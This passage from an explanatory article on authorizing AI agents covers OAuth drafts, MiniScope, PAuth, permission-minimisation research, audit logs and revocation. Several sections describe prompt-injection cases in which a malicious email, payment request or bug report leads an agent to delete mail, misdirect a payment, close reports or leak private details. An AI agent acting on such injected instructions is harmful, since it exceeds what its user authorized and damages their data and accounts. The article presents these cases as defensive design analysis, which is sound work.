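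Discussions in the autumn produced no agreed standard for agents acting on a user's behalf. Participants at a meeting on 14 September discussed a new way to tie tokens to keys, but Flanagan cautions that the working group can discuss a proposal without accepting it. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. On 3 December, the OAuth group's chair asked members whether to adopt a proposal that would let authorization servers announce that they require DPoP (Shekh-Yusef, 2026, *Cal for adoption*).

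More has happened outside the OAuth group. Another IETF group, which works on software identities, adopted the draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, which proposes best practices built on existing standards. Hardt's AAuth is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, according to *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026). An unrelated proposal, also called AAuth, would extend OAuth instead, so a buyer whose supplier promises "AAuth support" has to ask which proposal the supplier means.

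### Stating the amount or the item

Rich Authorization Requests, the OAuth extension mentioned earlier, appear in a standard called RFC 9396. For the developer's task, a request could contain these details:

```
{
  "type": "issue_label",
  "actions": ["add"],
  "repository": "shop-app",
  "issue": 212,
  "label": "crash"
}
```

If the user approved this and the code host enforced every field, the agent could not label report 213 or close report 212. A bank could use the same format for a payment of $100 to Bob. The format is a published standard, but each service has to define and check its own request types. The "issue_label" type is invented, and the GitHub permissions described earlier include nothing equivalent to it.

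The user would have to approve each new set of values, so structured requests suit occasional large payments better than a morning of sorting bug reports.

*OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting the service determine when such approval is necessary. A code host could let an agent add ordinary labels under the existing grant but require separate authorization for deletions. The service has the details of each operation, so it can apply this rule even if the agent's application has turned its own prompts off. The draft was on the OAuth group's agenda in July (IETF, 2026), but it is still an individual proposal.

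### Choosing the smallest set of scopes for a task

Software could also work out which existing scopes a task needs, which would require no change at the services. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, built a system that does this. MiniScope sits between the agent and the user's accounts and keeps the credentials away from the agent. It starts with no permissions and handles a request in four steps:

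1. The agent submits a plan listing the tool calls it expects to make.
2. MiniScope looks up which scopes allow each call, and treats a scope that allows more calls as more sensitive.
3. An optimisation program finds the least sensitive set of scopes that covers the whole plan. If the user hasn't already granted these, MiniScope asks for them.
4. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes before passing it on.

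Suppose a user asks an agent to find events in her email and add them to her calendar. The agent would get permission to read mail and write to the calendar, but not to delete mail. If a malicious message contained instructions to delete everything, MiniScope would block the call even if the model was fooled into making it.

The researchers tested this with invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. MiniScope added at most 7% to the running time. When the researchers had language models choose the permissions instead, commercial models' choices were 70–83% optimal by the researchers' measure, and open models' choices were 20–34% optimal. Using the same calculation, they found that six real connectors had more access than they needed.

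It is less clear how much work this would leave for the user. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope's confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. The simulation involved no real people, and the design assumes that users decide correctly when prompted, which is hard to accept given the tests with planted requests.

MiniScope also can't prevent misuse within a scope, such as closing every bug report, because it checks what kind of call the agent makes, not whether the user wanted it.

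### When no permission is the smallest

A task may also have no single smallest sufficient permission. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) examines the permission tables that Google publishes for 517 programming interfaces and those that Microsoft publishes for Graph, its interface to mail, files and other business data. The paper compares permissions by the operations they allow, and treats one as smaller than another if it allows only some of the same operations and nothing else. Two permissions can both be enough for a task while each allows an operation the other doesn't, so neither is smaller.

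For example, an agent that needs to read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, can use either of two scopes:

| Scope | Operations allowed | Services reached | Operations that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bigquery" | 286 | 10 | 144 |
| "cloud-platform.read-only" | 565 | 27 | 61 |

Someone worried about leaks might prefer the first, since it reaches fewer services, while someone worried about damage might prefer the second. Xu counts 61 operations under the "read-only" scope as changes. A few may be harmless, because the count is based mainly on the type of web request each operation uses, but a user still can't rely on the scope's name alone.

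Xu found that 3.2% of 2,822 Google tasks had no single smallest choice of permission, compared with 29.8% of 493 Microsoft tasks in which an agent acts for a user with a work account. The alternatives can differ greatly in how much they allow. To edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel, an agent could hold a permission that allows six operations or one that allows 265, but the 265 don't include all six. Xu generated these tasks from the structure of the tables, so the percentages don't show how often real agents face such a choice.

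Microsoft's four-level privilege rating often doesn't distinguish between the available permissions. For example, two permissions for managing OAuth grants have the same rating, although one gives access to 355 endpoints (addresses that accept a particular request) and the other to 11.

Language models were also unreliable at choosing permissions. Xu gave six models lists that mixed minimal permissions with unnecessarily large ones. The models chose a minimal permission 99.0% of the time, but in 22.1% of decisions, another option was less risky on at least one of Xu's four measures and no riskier on the others. The measures were the number of operations, the number of changes, the services reached and any administrative access.

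MiniScope needs its own rule to break such ties, and Xu notes that its designers don't discuss whether the answer is unique. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. This is probably worth the extra reading for an administrator who sets up an agent for a whole company, but it is less promising for an employee who has to choose in the middle of other work. Providers could remove many of the conflicts by adding permissions between the broad and narrow ones they already offer.

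Despite this problem, it still makes sense to add permissions gradually, as MCP recommends. Xu simulated 23,448 sequences of Google operations in which an agent took the narrowest available permission at each step. In at least 98.8% of them, the agent ended with as small a set of permissions as the whole job allowed.

### Permission for exactly one task

Sharma and colleagues avoid choosing a scope at all. In their design, called PAuth, each service receives the user's task and works out which calls the task requires. Suppose the user writes: "If the balance of my Citi credit card is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account." PAuth handles it as follows:

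1. The user signs the text, so the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy.
2. A language model at each bank translates the task into a short program. Ordinary software turns this into a rule for each expected call. Chase's rule allows one payment, to the Citi card, for a quarter of the balance, if the balance is over $1,000.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a digital signature.
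4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches Citi's signed answer. Chase checks the signature, repeats the calculation and makes the payment.

If a prompt injection made the agent request a payment of $301, or a payment to someone called John, the request would not match the rule, and Chase would ask the user about that specific payment. The agent needs no general permission to make transfers, and it keeps no permission after the task ends.

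The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks in simulated banking, shopping, travel and office services. When the tasks spelled out every detail, PAuth allowed all 100 without asking the user. The researchers also altered 634 calls, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition. PAuth referred all of these to the user, who could still approve them.

With the original, less precise wording, PAuth allowed only 71 of the 100 tasks to run without a question. The other 29 left out a detail or referred to a file for it. The developer's tasks would often have the same problem. "Add the label 'crash' to report 212" includes all the details, but with "Label the new bug report", the agent chooses the label by reading the report, so the code host can't calculate it in advance. The agent could rewrite the task to include the label, but the user would have to read the new version carefully before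 signing it, because a malicious report might have influenced the choice.

PAuth also requires more trust in the services. Each one sees the full text of the task, and its language model has to translate that text correctly. Four models did so for every task tested, but the paper acknowledges that the tasks were favourable. Every service involved also has to pay for its own translation, which averaged between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, depending on the model.

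The main obstacle is that existing services don't check calls this way. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an organisation could run a trusted intermediary that holds the ordinary OAuth tokens and checks each call before passing it on. The services would not have to change, but anyone who broke into the intermediary could do everything those tokens allow.

### What the log shows

If an agent uses a token that names only the user, the service's log may also name only the user. WorkOS, which sells identity software, points out that the log entry would look the same whether the request came from the user's agent, a script, or someone who had stolen the user's session. If a harmful comment appeared, the team wouldn't know whether to question the developer, disconnect the agent or look for an intruder.

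With delegation, a service can record both the user and the agent, as in this invented pair of entries:

| Token | Log entry |
|---|---|
| Names only the user | 10:14, dev-17 commented on report 212 |
| Names the user and the agent | 10:14, label-agent commented on report 212 for dev-17 |

The team can use the second entry to find the agent's other actions and disconnect the right software. The entry names the agent only if the service copies the name from the token into the log. It doesn't show what the developer asked for, whether anyone approved a prompt, or which email the text came from. The agent's application may have that information, so an investigator needs its records as well. Matching the two sets of records is much easier if both include the time and a request identifier.

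### What revoking access stops

Revoking a grant should stop the agent from using its tokens and from renewing them. Senarath's draft lists other events that could trigger this, such as disabling the user's account, the agent's identity or the client application. If an agent has its own identity, an administrator can shut it down for everyone who connected it without locking them out of their accounts.

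Revocation may not take effect immediately. Some services verify a token's signature without contacting the authorization server, and unless they also check for revocation, they will accept the token until it expires. The sample token in Senarath's draft lasts an hour, which is long enough for an agent to send many emails.

Revocation also doesn't unsend the agent's messages or delete the data it copied elsewhere. A login stored on the developer's laptop is a separate credential and keeps working. Anything the agent created that has its own access may keep working too. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the examples of passwords for other software, new accounts, rented computers and further agents. Getting a refund for a rented computer doesn't necessarily disable the credential that came with it.

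Zhu and Wang propose quarantining each new resource until software has checked what it can actually do. In a test, their reference version accepted all 20 harmless sequences of actions and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, but the researchers wrote these sequences themselves. The method works only if every new resource goes through the check. Without such a system, a team that disconnects an agent has to look for what it left behind, starting with new credentials, collaborators, webhooks and running machines.

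### The developer's connection, narrowed

The developer wanted a label on one bug report and had connected a whole code host and a mailbox. With options that exist today, a better setup would be:

- **Code host:** a GitHub App installed on one repository, with permission to read and write issues and no access to code.
- **Mailbox:** no connection, because labelling a report doesn't require one.
- **Laptop:** no other GitHub logins or tokens that the agent can reach.
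- **Afterwards:** the developer revokes the authorization if no further labelling is planned.

The agent can no longer change the product's code, read the developer's other private repositories or copy a customer's email into a public comment. If it later needs to summarise complaints, the developer can connect the mailbox with read-only access in a separate session that cannot post or send anything.

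Permission to write to issues still covers much more than one label. If the agent misreads its task or follows a malicious report, it can do the following anywhere in that repository:

- Add wrong labels or remove correct ones, so that urgent reports go unnoticed.
- Rewrite the title or text of a report and lose details that the team needs.
- Close reports about faults that nobody has fixed.
- Assign work to the wrong people.
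- Post comments that are false or offensive, or that repeat private details from another report.
- Trigger other software, if the project has a bot that acts on comments.

The developer can reverse most changes to labels, assignments and open or closed status, but someone has to notice them first. Blocking the agent's comment tool would remove two of the more serious risks, if the agent has no other way to use its token. Stopping the agent from closing reports is harder because it needs the same "issue_write" tool to add labels, so the agent's application would have to check the inputs of each call.
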